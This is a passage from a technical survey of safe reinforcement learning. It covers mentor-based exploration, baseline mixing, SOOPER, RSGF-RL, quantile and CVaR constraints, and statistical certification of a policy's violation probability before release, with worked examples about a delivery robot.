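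The result assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment. A robot whose designer supplies a safe policy and a bound on its simulator's error can rule out most of them, so it does not need to try everything. The theorem is therefore consistent with the guarantees in the table, and it shows that they depend on such prior knowledge. It does not predict when the harm occurs, because it describes an infinite future.

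### Asking a mentor for help

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the actions. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

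In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already proved a regret bound for a similar arrangement. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, usually acts as if an environment sampled from it were the true one, and delegates to an advisor when a separate test triggers it. The bound does not require episodes or a trap-free environment. It covers only finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions, so with enough time the agent could in principle ask about every state.

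*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments with infinitely many states, such as streets where a delivery robot never sees exactly the same scene twice. Its assumption, called local generalisation, is that what the agent has learned in one state carries over to similar states, but less reliably the more they differ. The agent asks for help when the current state is far from anything it has seen, and the mentor shows it what to do before it acts. The total reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of time steps, so the average loss and the rate of requests tend to zero.

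That tendency can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a state, their regret grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the average loss per step after a million steps is about 0.03 with n = 1 and about 0.53 with n = 10. Reducing the loss to 0.1 with n = 10 would take 10²² steps. The theorem shows that safe learning without resets is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a realistic training time for a robot with a camera.

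Irreversible harm also needs a stricter measure than a falling average. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes this point about rival results, whose bounds imply that the average chance of catastrophe per step tends to zero. An average of 1% over 10,000 steps still means 100 expected catastrophes. The paper's algorithm uses a mentor to make the total chance of catastrophe over the whole period tend to zero. The rival results use no mentor, but they assume a known policy that is safe with some margin, periodic resets, and costs that the agent can observe.

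A mentor is a practical option where a person already supervises the machine, as a backup driver does. The person must be available whenever the agent asks for help, which is mostly early in learning, and must know a safe action in situations unfamiliar to the agent. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, it will not ask. Without such supervision, designers usually rely on a baseline policy.

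### Mixing a candidate with the baseline

Suppose the agent has a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most β, which is below the budget d, and a candidate policy that appears to earn more reward. The agent does not know the candidate's expected cost, but it can compute an upper estimate, w, from its data so far. If w is at most d, the agent can run the candidate. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a rule for the case where w is above d, building on a 2025 algorithm by Stradi and colleagues.

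At the start of each episode, the agent runs the baseline with probability q and the candidate with probability 1 − q, and keeps to its choice for the whole episode. The expected cost is then at most qβ + (1 − q)w. Setting this equal to d and solving for q gives

q = (w − d) / (w − β).

The candidate runs with the remaining probability, (d − β)/(w − β). The numerator is the margin m, so a baseline with a larger margin allows more exploration. The table uses d = 1.

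| Candidate's pessimistic cost, w | Baseline's cost, β | Margin, m | Candidate runs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 17% of episodes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5% of episodes |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44% of episodes |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 80% of episodes |

The agent calculates w pessimistically, from the highest costs and the highest chances of reaching costly states that are consistent with its data. As it gathers data, w moves closer to the candidate's true cost. If that cost is within the budget, w eventually falls below d and the baseline is no longer needed. The agent selects the candidate optimistically, using the lowest plausible costs, so that it does not discard a good policy for lack of data. The candidate runs with positive probability from the start, which is how the agent learns about policies it cannot yet certify as safe.

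The rule limits the expected cost averaged over the coin flip. With w = 3 and β = 0.6, about one episode in six runs a policy whose expected cost may be three times the budget. The training condition still holds because the coin flip is formally part of the policy πₖ, just as the random choice between two streets was part of the delivery robot's best policy. People in the street during one of those episodes may still find the risk unacceptable. A designer who wants the limit to apply after the coin has landed needs a different method, one that runs only certified policies or intervenes during the episode.

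Zuo and Stradi also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, the transition probabilities do not change, and each episode's costs come from the same distribution. Rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The designer must also supply the number β, not just state that the policy is safe. Under these conditions, there is a high probability, which the designer can choose, that every episode meets every cost constraint.

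### What a small margin costs

If the baseline has a small margin, the agent spends most of its early episodes running a mediocre policy, and the lost reward counts as regret. In earlier work, the margin affected the whole learning run. The DOPE+ algorithm, for example, has a regret bound of order √K/m + 1/m², where K is the number of episodes and m is the margin, so halving the margin doubles the term that grows with K.

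Zuo and Stradi noticed that the agent doesn't have to keep the baseline it starts with. Some other policy may have a much larger margin. They write ρ for the largest margin that any policy can achieve. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, using the mixing rule to stay within budget during the search, and then adopts that policy as its new baseline. Its regret is of order

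√K/ρ + 1/(mρ).

They also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that no algorithm that stays within budget in every episode can improve the dependence on K, m and ρ by more than logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation explains the second term. After i runs of a candidate, the uncertainty about its cost is about 1/√i. If the candidate's true margin is ρ, it looks unsafe until the uncertainty falls to ρ, which takes about 1/ρ² runs. Until then, its pessimistic excess is about 1/√i, so the mixing rule runs it in only a fraction of about m√i of the episodes, and successive runs are about 1/(m√i) episodes apart. Summing these gaps over the 1/ρ² runs gives about 2/(mρ) episodes.

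The table compares the two bounds for K = 10,000, with constants and logarithms left out.

| Initial margin, m | Largest margin, ρ | √K/m + 1/m² | √K/ρ + 1/(mρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1,100 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

When a much safer policy exists, a small initial margin causes a one-off delay that doesn't grow with K. When no policy has much slack, as in the last row, staying safe greatly hampers learning throughout and a better algorithm will not help, so the designer has to loosen the budget or change the task. In the second row, the designer can shorten the delay by measuring the baseline more carefully before learning starts, because m depends on the proven bound β rather than the baseline's true cost.

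An agent that starts without a baseline can still learn one if it is allowed to exceed the budget while learning. Zuo and Stradi cite an algorithm from the 2025 work that does this. The sum of its positive excesses over the budget is of order 1/ρ⁴, however long it runs. The value of 1/ρ⁴ is 16 at ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 at ρ = 0.1.

### SOOPER: handing over during the episode

The mixing rule chooses a policy once per episode and runs it to the end, whereas SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, chooses at every step. SOOPER also works with continuous states and actions, such as a car's speed and steering angle, which the mixing rule's finite tables do not cover.

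The designer first trains a cautious baseline policy in a simulator or on recorded data. SOOPER also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks trained on the same data. SOOPER treats the model as uncertain where the networks' predictions differ widely.

During an episode, the exploring policy proposes an action. SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the baseline for the rest of the episode, and adds a penalty for every step at which the model is uncertain. It then adds this pessimistic estimate to the cost so far. If the total is below d, the robot takes the proposed action; otherwise, the baseline chooses the action.

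Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 3, has incurred a cost of 1.2, and proposes to cut between two market stalls. The model predicts an average cost of 1.1 for taking this shortcut and then retreating to the canal path, and the uncertainty penalty is 0.5. The total is 2.8, so the robot goes ahead. A pedestrian then comes close, and the cost so far rises to 1.5. The next shortcut has a pessimistic remaining cost of 1.6, which would bring the total to 3.1, so the baseline takes over. The baseline can take over safely because SOOPER accepted the previous action only after checking that the baseline could continue from there and finish within budget on average.

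SOOPER replaces individual actions, as a safety filter does, but checks them against the whole episode's budget. After each episode, it updates the model and retrains the exploring policy inside it. A simulated episode ends as soon as the baseline would have taken over, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from there. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the hand-over where it can safely earn more reward itself. Because the hand-over rule limits cost, this training is ordinary reinforcement learning without constraints. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages the agent to collect data that will later make the hand-over less frequent.

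With probability at least 1 − α, every episode stays within the budget and the average reward lost per episode tends to zero. The proof relies on the following assumptions.

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, and the designer knows a limit on how fast.
- The true dynamics belong to a known class of functions, with a known limit on their complexity, and the model's error bars are correct.
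- The baseline meets the budget under all dynamics that are plausible at the start. From every state, its expected remaining cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.
- The agent returns to a starting state after each episode.

The assumption about the baseline is stronger than it may seem, because the exploring policy takes the robot to places where the baseline would never go, and the baseline has to be able to act cautiously from there. A baseline that knows only the canal path can't do this from the middle of the market square. The guarantee is also limited to the expected discounted cost.

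The theoretical uncertainty penalty is large because it contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and a second factor that grows with the number of state variables. With γ = 0.99 and four state variables, these two factors alone multiply the model's uncertainty by 297. Vignola and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SOOPER, criticise this type of method as too cautious and say its exploration bonuses need careful tuning.

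Their own algorithm drops the penalty and requires each new policy to meet a slightly tightened budget in every one of M sampled models of the dynamics. It maximizes reward alone unless the resulting episode would provide too little information. Their proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, and that number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For four state variables, an error of 5% and moderate values for the other constants in their formula (B = 2 and φ = 1), M is about 490,000. They report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the guarantee no longer holds with so few.

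### How SOOPER performed in tests

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. It compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also falls back on a backup policy, and with two general-purpose CMDP algorithms that have no guarantees during learning. All the methods started from the same baseline, which came from a simulator with altered physics, and then continued learning under the true physics. The researchers estimated cost by averaging over 128 episodes and recorded the highest value during training. SOOPER was the only method to stay within budget on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of any other method that met the constraint.

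SOOPER also stayed within budget in two harder settings. In one, the agent had to swing up a pole using only small greyscale camera images. In the other, the baseline came entirely from two million recorded steps of a navigation task, with no simulator.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The policy issued commands 60 times a second, and delays in the motors and the motion-tracking system made the car harder to control. The baseline came from a physics simulator, and the agent learned on the real car. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned roughly twice the baseline's reward, and the measured cost stayed within budget throughout.

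This is direct evidence of training safety on a physical machine, which is rare in this literature, but the sample is small. Even if all five learning runs were safe, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. The averages over 128 simulated episodes show that the expected cost was within budget, but not how high the cost was in the worst episodes. The open problems listed in the paper are learning without resets and handling constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states.

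### RSGF-RL: constraining each policy update

SOOPER allows the exploring policy to be unsafe and intervenes when it acts. Mestres and colleagues instead try to keep the policy itself safe. Their method, RSGF-RL (robust safe gradient flow for reinforcement learning), starts from a safe policy and restricts how far each update can change it. It needs no model of the environment and no baseline to take over during an episode.

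A neural-network policy consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters, and learning changes them in small steps. An ordinary algorithm moves in the direction that increases reward fastest. RSGF-RL picks the direction ξ that is closest to this one among those that satisfy

aV + g·ξ + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

V is the estimated cost minus the budget, g is the gradient of the cost (how fast the cost changes with each parameter), and a and b are positive constants the designer chooses. The last term keeps the step short, because a gradient predicts the effect of only small changes. For a policy with one parameter and a = b = g = 1, the condition allows the following steps.

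| Estimated cost minus budget, V | Allowed values of ξ | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −2.34 to 0.34 | May rise a little |
| 0 | −2 to 0 | May not rise |
| 0.4 | −1.45 to −0.55 | Must fall |

The algorithm multiplies ξ by a step size before it changes the parameters. With a step size of 0.5, a policy that is 0.4 below the budget can use up at most about 0.17 of that slack in one update. The closer the policy is to the budget, the less of the remaining slack an update can use. If no direction satisfies the condition (in this example, when V is above 0.5), the algorithm updates the policy only to reduce cost, without regard to reward.

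If the agent knew V and g exactly and took small enough steps, a policy that starts safe would remain safe after every update. In practice, the agent estimates both from rollouts, which are trial episodes with the current policy. Because these estimates contain errors, the guarantee described earlier allows a small excess and a growing chance of failure. If the first policy is unsafe, the bound on the excess shrinks with every update towards the same small level.

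The number of rollouts per update, N, has to be at least the larger of

2B² ln(4/x) / ε² and 2pG² ln(4p/x) / ε².

Here x is the permitted chance of failure per update, ε is the permitted sampling error, and p is the number of parameters. For a single rollout, B limits the cost estimate and G limits each component of the gradient estimate. With B = G = 1, ε = 0.05, x = 0.0001 and p = 100,000, the first expression, for the cost, gives about 8,500 rollouts, and the second, for the gradient, gives about 1.8 billion. The gradient needs far more rollouts because the errors in its 100,000 components add up, and their combined size must stay below ε. A policy with 100 parameters would need about 1.2 million rollouts per update.

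In one task, Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to squat by running 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 24 steps per update. Each update used 98,304 steps, or fewer than 200 full ten-second episodes. The whole training run took about 590 million steps, or about 1.2 million episodes. The formula requires about 1,500 times that many episodes for a single update.

They acknowledge that their experiments meet neither the rollout condition nor the step-size condition. The theory also requires a limit on the systematic error of the estimates, but the usual shortcuts of practical reinforcement learning introduce errors for which they have no tight limit. For a crawling task, they tightened the constraint gradually during training, which the analysis does not directly cover. Their guarantees are also loose compared with the safety they observed. With the settings for the squatting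 robot, for example, the bound guarantees only that an initial violation shrinks by about 6% over roughly 6,000 updates.

In the experiments, RSGF-RL keeps updates proposed by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training robot controllers, if they satisfy the condition and replaces them if they don't. Over five repetitions of each task, simulated humanoids trained this way to walk, squat and crawl broke their posture limits less often than with PPO alone. A small drone that had to avoid moving obstacles also broke its limits less often. For squatting, the method was safer than a Lagrange-multiplier version of PPO at a very similar reward, and it was safer and earned more reward than constrained policy optimisation.

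PPO with a well-chosen penalty for violations did about as well on the squatting task, but the right penalty is as hard to guess in advance as it was for the delivery robot. On the drone task, increasing the penalties made PPO's training unstable, while RSGF-RL needed little adjustment.

The finished policies then ran on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that people moved towards it. All the learning had taken place in simulation, where a violation harms nobody, so RSGF-RL has not yet been tested while learning on a machine that can crash, as SOOPER was with its race car.

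## Training a policy that rarely exceeds its budget

Deployment safety limits the violation probability to at most δ, but most algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes limit the expected cost. Markov's inequality states all that an average alone can guarantee about the violation probability. If X is the total cost of an episode and is never negative, then

P(X ≥ d) ≤ E[X] / d.

This holds because episodes that cost d or more contribute at least d · P(X ≥ d) to the average. If a policy uses its whole expected budget, E[X] = d, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability. The true violation probability can be nearly that high. Suppose d = 3, 99% of the delivery robot's trips cost 3.01, and the rest cost nothing. The average cost is 2.98, which is within budget. Markov's inequality gives a bound of 99.3%, and the true violation probability is 99%.

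The inequality also provides a simple training method. The designer tightens the limit on the expected cost from d to δd and trains the policy with any algorithm for expected costs. If the policy meets the new limit, its violation probability cannot exceed δ. With d = 3 and δ = 0.01, the new limit is 0.03. This limit is often far too cautious. If every trip along the high street cost exactly 2, no trip would exceed the budget, yet the average would be about 67 times the new limit. Less cautious methods use more information about the cost than its average.

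### Penalising the violation itself

The most direct method gives each training episode an indicator cost, which is 1 if the episode exceeded the budget and 0 if it did not. The expected value of this cost is the violation probability p, so the constraint becomes E[indicator] ≤ δ. The algorithm can estimate the gradient of p from rollouts with the formula

∇p = E[ indicator × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

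Each term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. Moving against the gradient therefore makes the actions in violating episodes less likely. The method needs no model of the environment and no approximation of the constraint.

The indicator's weakness is that episodes without a violation contribute zero to the gradient estimate. If the violation probability p is 0.01, 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violation and give an estimated gradient of exactly zero; at p = 0.001, 90% do. Estimating a p of 0.01 to within about 10% of its value takes 10,000 episodes. The indicator also penalises every action in a violating episode of 1,000 steps equally, even if only a few of them caused the violation. Early in training, nearly every episode may exceed the budget, and the indicator then hardly distinguishes better behaviour from worse.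 Mestres and colleagues found that an indicator cost tended to stall learning, possibly because it is so sparse, and did not use it in their robot experiments.

Lu and Yi trained a policy this way on a small artificial task. The agent chooses a safe or a risky action at each of eight decision points. The risky action gives a reward of 0.72 to 0.87, compared with 0.45 for the safe action, but its probability of leading to a failure state is 1.4% to 4%, compared with 0.2% for the safe action. They requested a violation probability of at most δ = 0.13 and tightened the limit to 0.123 during training to leave room for error. The resulting policy had a true violation probability of 0.126, which was above the tightened limit but within the requested one. Its reward was about 5% below the best they could find by numerical search.

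Training used 168 million simulated episodes, even though the policy had only eight parameters, one for each decision point, and violations were fairly common. At a violation rate of 13%, a batch of 128 episodes contains about 17 violations, while at 1% it would contain one or two.

### Counting unsafe steps

Where a violation means entering an unsafe state, the algorithm can charge for each unsafe step instead of waiting for a verdict on the whole episode. Let Uₜ be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, in an episode of T steps. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

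P(any Uₜ = 1) ≤ Σ P(Uₜ = 1) = E[ Σ Uₜ ].

The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is an ordinary expected cost. If it is at most δ, so is the violation probability. In their appendix, Mestres and colleagues spread the allowance δ evenly over the episode and define the cost of step t as

Uₜ − δ/T.

An unsafe step then adds 1 − δ/T to the episode's total, and a safe step subtracts δ/T. The total over a whole episode is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the policy satisfies the chance constraint if the expected total is at most zero. With T = 500 and δ = 0.01, an unsafe step adds 0.99998 and a safe step subtracts 0.00002.

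Training used a smoother version of the cost, in which a safe state near the boundary earns less credit than one far from it. This version is never lower than the original cost, so the guarantee still holds. It also gives the policy a reason to move away from the boundary while it is still safe, but the incentive is small because the credit for an entire episode is at most δ.

Discounting the costs worked better in practice, but it weakens the guarantee because a violation late in the episode then counts for less. The bound on the violation probability rises from δ to κδ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the steps of the episode. For 500 steps, κ is about 1.3 at γ = 0.999 and about 30 at γ = 0.99. In the second case, a target violation probability of 0.01 guarantees only a bound of 0.30. Dividing the credit per step by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint stricter.

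The union bound is loosest when failures last many steps. If an episode contains a failure with probability p and each failure lasts 20 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 20p. Keeping that number at or below δ requires p ≤ δ/20. For δ = 0.01, this allows one failure in 2,000 episodes instead of one in 100. The humanoid robots of Mestres and colleagues made 50 decisions per second, so a stumble of 0.4 seconds lasts 20 steps.

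The designer can remove the excess caution by ending the episode at the first unsafe step. The number of unsafe steps is then 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the violation probability. If the episode has to continue, the designer can count only the first unsafe step, provided the state records whether one has already happened.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Under a cumulative budget, no location is unsafe in itself, so the designer can add the remaining budget z to the state. This variable starts at the full budget d, and after each step with cost c the algorithm updates it to (z − c)/γ, or to z − c without discounting. The episode exceeds its budget exactly when z falls below zero, so states with negative z count as unsafe.

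Suppose the robot has a budget of 3. On half of its trips it reaches a junction having spent nothing, and on the other half it has spent 2. From there, a shortcut costs 2 and a detour costs nothing. If the policy's only input is the robot's location, the robot exceeds the budget on half of the trips on which it takes the shortcut. To meet δ = 0.01, it can take the shortcut on at most 2% of trips. If the input also includes the remaining budget, the robot can take the shortcut whenever it has 3 left, which is half of all trips, and never exceed the budget.

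Sauté RL, an algorithm that Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, includes the remaining budget z in the state and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget has run out. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy. Wachi and colleagues classify Sauté RL as a method for keeping within the budget with probability 1, guaranteed after convergence but not during training. This requirement is stricter than deployment safety, which allows a small probability δ of exceeding the budget. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, no policy meets the stricter requirement, and a finite penalty again trades violations against reward. A designer who accepts a small δ can keep z in the state and constrain the probability that z becomes negative to at most δ.

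The larger state makes learning harder because the policy must learn how to act at every level of remaining budget. Discounting also causes a problem, since dividing by γ makes an unused budget grow. With γ = 0.99, a robot that has used none of its budget of 3 after 200 steps has about 22 available for its next action.

The state can also include other summaries of the past. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) limits the highest cost of any single step in an episode, which suits hazards such as the force of a gripper. The state includes the highest cost so far, and the algorithm counts only increases over it, so the increases add up to the episode's maximum. The algorithm then requires the mean of this maximum plus k times its variance to stay below the limit. This keeps the maximum below the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²v + 1),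 where v is the smallest variance of any policy. With v = 0.25, a probability of 99% needs k ≈ 20. For a policy with that variance, this is a margin of ten standard deviations, whereas a normal distribution would need 2.3. The margin is wide because the bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

### Constraining a quantile or a tail average

The (1 − δ) quantile of the cost is the smallest value that at least a fraction 1 − δ of episodes stay within. For δ = 0.1 and 100 episodes, it is roughly the tenth-highest cost. The quantile is at most d exactly when the violation probability is at most δ, so the two constraints are equivalent. The quantile has the advantage of being in the same units as the budget, so with a budget of 15, the Lagrange multiplier can rise more steeply for a quantile of 60 than for one of 16.

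Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the gradient of the quantile directly from rollouts. If F(x) is the probability that an episode costs at most x, and f is the corresponding density, the gradient of the quantile q is

∇q = −∇F(q) / f(q).

They estimate ∇F(q) as for an indicator cost, but with the current quantile as the threshold instead of the budget. About a fraction δ of episodes always lies above that quantile, so the signal persists even when budget violations become rare. The density is hard to estimate, but it is always positive, so leaving it out doesn't change the gradient's direction, only its length. For very small δ the method still needs large batches, since 100 episodes contain little information about the worst one in a thousand.

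Li and colleagues also corrected an imbalance in how the Lagrange multiplier updates. With a budget of 15 and a quantile of 60 early in training, the multiplier rises in proportion to the excess of 45, but it can never fall in proportion to more than 15, because the quantile cannot go below zero. The multiplier therefore overshoots, and the policy stays too cautious for a long time. While most of the recent quantiles exceed the budget, their "tilted" update uses a small step size for increases and a large one for decreases. With their example smoothing constant of 0.1, the step for decreases is 11 times as large at the start of training. Slower increases in the penalty can prolong the unsafe phase of training, so the method is better suited to training in simulation than on real streets.

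The quantile doesn't depend on how far the worst episodes exceed it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average cost of the worst fraction δ of episodes. CVaR is never smaller than the quantile, so keeping CVaR within the budget d also keeps the probability of exceeding d within δ. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer setting a premium would prefer CVaR, while a carmaker that has to guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident needs the quantile.

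Suppose a policy's cost per episode follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5. For δ = 0.1, the quantile is 11.5 and the CVaR is 16.5. With a budget of 15, the policy satisfies the quantile constraint but violates the CVaR constraint, even though it exceeds the budget in only 5% of episodes.

CVaR is a cautious choice only if the algorithm estimates it well. WCSAC, a CVaR method that Jung and colleagues tested, models the cost with a normal distribution, which has a thin tail. For the same exponential cost with δ = 0.01 and a budget of 20, this gives a CVaR of 18.3, so the algorithm accepts the policy even though its true violation probability is 1.8%. Jung and colleagues' own algorithm, QCPO, fits a Weibull distribution to the tail, which can decay quickly or slowly. It then adds an extra cost to each step so that the expected total approximates the quantile, which allows it to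 use standard methods for expected costs. The derivation assumes that each action has a predictable result and that each update changes the policy only slightly.

### Requested and achieved violation rates

Jung and colleagues compared these methods on three simulated tasks in which a robot has 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as possible. Each step in contact with an obstacle counts as 1 toward a budget of 15. In the easiest task the goals alternate predictably, in the second they appear at random, and in the third the obstacles also move. The researchers trained each method ten times.

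A Lagrange-multiplier method for expected cost kept the average cost close to 15, as intended, but the cost exceeded 15 in about 35% of episodes. QCPO kept the rate of exceeding the budget close to the requested 10% and 20% on all three tasks. WCSAC met its limits only on the easiest task, even though its CVaR constraint is stricter in theory.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with their algorithm, TQPO, on the same kinds of task and with the same budget. They trained each method five times. The table shows violation rates calculated from their safety probabilities.

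| Task | Requested limit | QCPO: violations | QCPO: reward | TQPO: violations | TQPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable goals | 10% | 8% | 8.6 | 11% | 16.1 |
| Predictable goals | 5% | 3% | 2.1 | 5% | 14.2 |
| Random goals | 10% | 9% | 10.0 | 10% | 14.4 |
| Random goals | 5% | 3% | 3.5 | 6% | 12.5 |
| Moving obstacles | 10% | 8% | 0.33 | 10% | 0.77 |
| Moving obstacles | 5% | 6% | −1.43 | 7% | −0.66 |

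TQPO earned more reward in every row, especially at the 5% limit. Both methods trained for the same number of rounds, so part of the gain came from recovering faster from excessive caution. Without the tilted update, TQPO's reward at the 5% limit fell from 14.2 to 10.3 with predictable goals and from 12.5 to 5.3 with random ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that TQPO fully meets the safety requirements, but its average violation rate was above the limit in three of the six rows. QCPO's was above it in one. The excesses are one or two percentage points, and the rates varied by about one point between training runs. Even small excesses matter because the limit, δ, is a maximum rather than a target. A developer who needs a violation rate of at most 5% should train with a limit of perhaps 3% and then measure the rate on fresh episodes.

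### Computing the violation probability step by step

The methods so far learn about violations by running whole episodes. If there are few enough states, the algorithm can instead calculate the violation probability from the transition probabilities. Lu and Yi's version, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate, is a table of the probability that the budget will run out before the episode ends, for every combination of state, remaining budget and time.

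The algorithm fills in the table backwards. At the end of the episode, an entry is 1 if the remaining budget is negative and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step, an entry is the average of the entries that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot has two streets left, each of which is crowded with probability 0.1, and a crowded street uses 2 units of the budget. Before the last street, the violation probability is 0.1 with a remaining budget of 1 and 0 with a remaining budget of 3. A robot that enters the first street with a budget of 3 therefore has a violation probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01. With a budget of 1, it would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

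The algorithm takes two precautions to turn this calculation into a guarantee. It rounds costs up and the budget down, so the table stays finite and never understates the risk. It also replaces the unknown transition probabilities with the most dangerous ones consistent with the data. With high probability, the resulting table is valid for every policy at once, so the developer can look at the data before choosing a policy. Testing each policy separately would require many more samples, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

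Lu and Yi proved that their method needs close to the minimum amount of data that any method would need. This amount grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs, and it quadruples each time the developer halves the gap between δ and the violation probability of the policy used as the benchmark for reward.

Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when all the transition probabilities are known, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless one exists for a large class of other hard problems. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Each risky action is an item, with its reward as the value and its cost as the weight. Lu and Yi's guarantee therefore assumes that a solver is available. In their experiments, they avoided needing one by checking a short list of candidate policies one by one.

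In one experiment, the algorithm had to choose among 145 candidate policies for controlling a battery in a simulated power grid with 176 states and five actions. The cost measured how badly the transmission lines were overloaded, the budget was 0.30 and δ was 0.15. With up to 1,000 samples for each state–action pair, the algorithm reported that it could not certify any of the candidates. With 1,500 it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best candidate in all 60. All 599 policies it returned during the experiment stayed within the budget.

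For comparison, Lu and Yi ran a method based on Markov's inequality, which had to keep the expected cost below 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. It needed 20,000 samples per pair to certify anything, and 10,000 were not enough. Even with perfect knowledge of the grid, its best reward was 0.2% below that of the best candidate. On the task with eight decision points, the gap was 11%. The drawback of using Markov's inequality thus depends heavily on the problem, and may be mainly the need for extra data rather than lost reward.

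The certificates require a finite set of states, a known limit on how many states can follow each action, and a simulator that can start from any state. The table for the power grid has about 1.7 million entries (176 states × 198 budget levels × 48 time steps). The method cannot handle a humanoid robot with dozens of continuous joint angles and speeds.

### Matching the method to the hazard

For a single catastrophic event, such as a collision or a fall, the simplest approach is to end the episode when it happens and assign a cost of 1. An expected-cost constraint with a budget of δ is then the same as the chance constraint, and any algorithm for expected costs can enforce it. Because failures are rare, the policy has few to learn from. Adding a separate cost for near misses, such as passing within half a metre of a person, gives it more to learn from. Quantile methods do not suit this case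 because the cost is always 0 or 1. The quantile stays at 0 until the violation probability passes δ and then jumps to 1, so it does not show how close the policy is to the limit. Both QCPO and TQPO assume a cost that varies continuously.

A quantile constraint suits costs that accumulate gradually, such as energy use, wear or seconds spent too close to people, because the quantile then moves smoothly as the policy improves. Preferably, the state should include the remaining budget. If an excess of 100 is much worse than an excess of 1, CVaR is better, provided the algorithm does not assume that the cost distribution has a thin tail. For a small problem with a good simulator, a distributional certificate gives the strongest guarantee.

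Long episodes are hard for any method that learns from only one number per episode. A warehouse robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift, so 10 million simulated steps cover only about 35 shifts, too few to learn much about the worst 1%. A cost per unsafe step is more practical because the algorithm can learn from every part of the shift. The union bound can stay tight even over a long episode. If brief failures occur independently and their probabilities add up to 0.01, the true chance of at least one is about 0.00995. But discounting makes the guarantee useless over so many steps.

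The designer can also divide the shift into 16 half-hour episodes and allow each a violation probability of δ/16. By the union bound, the probability of a violation during the whole shift is then at most δ. Training episodes have to start in states where the previous half-hour might end, including ones with a low battery or a blocked aisle. If the budget applies to the whole shift, the remaining amount has to carry over from one half-hour to the next.

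## Certifying the violation probability before release

Training a policy to meet a violation limit does not guarantee that the finished policy meets it, as TQPO's small excesses over the limit showed. The developer therefore needs to test the finished policy separately. This test requires no knowledge of how the policy works or which algorithm trained it.

### The test procedure

1. Freeze the policy, including every filter, threshold and setting that affects its actions.
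2. Fix the budget d, the violation limit δ, the statistical error α and the number of test episodes N.
3. Draw N fresh, independent episodes from the conditions in which the policy will work.
4. Count the episodes whose cumulative cost exceeds d, and call this number k.
5. Compute an upper limit on the violation probability from k and N, and release the policy only if that limit is at most δ.

The standard choice for the last step is the Clopper–Pearson limit, published in 1934. It is the value of p at which k or fewer violations in N episodes would have a probability of exactly α:

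Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = α, summed over j = 0, …, k.

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of N. Whatever the true violation probability is, the computed limit falls below it in at most a fraction α of tests. The limit equals the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, which statistical software can compute.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance test on this limit for buyers who can only send observations to a vendor's policy and receive actions back. The paper rejects the normal approximation because it is unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. After five episodes without a violation, for example, the approximation gives an estimate of 0% with an error of zero.

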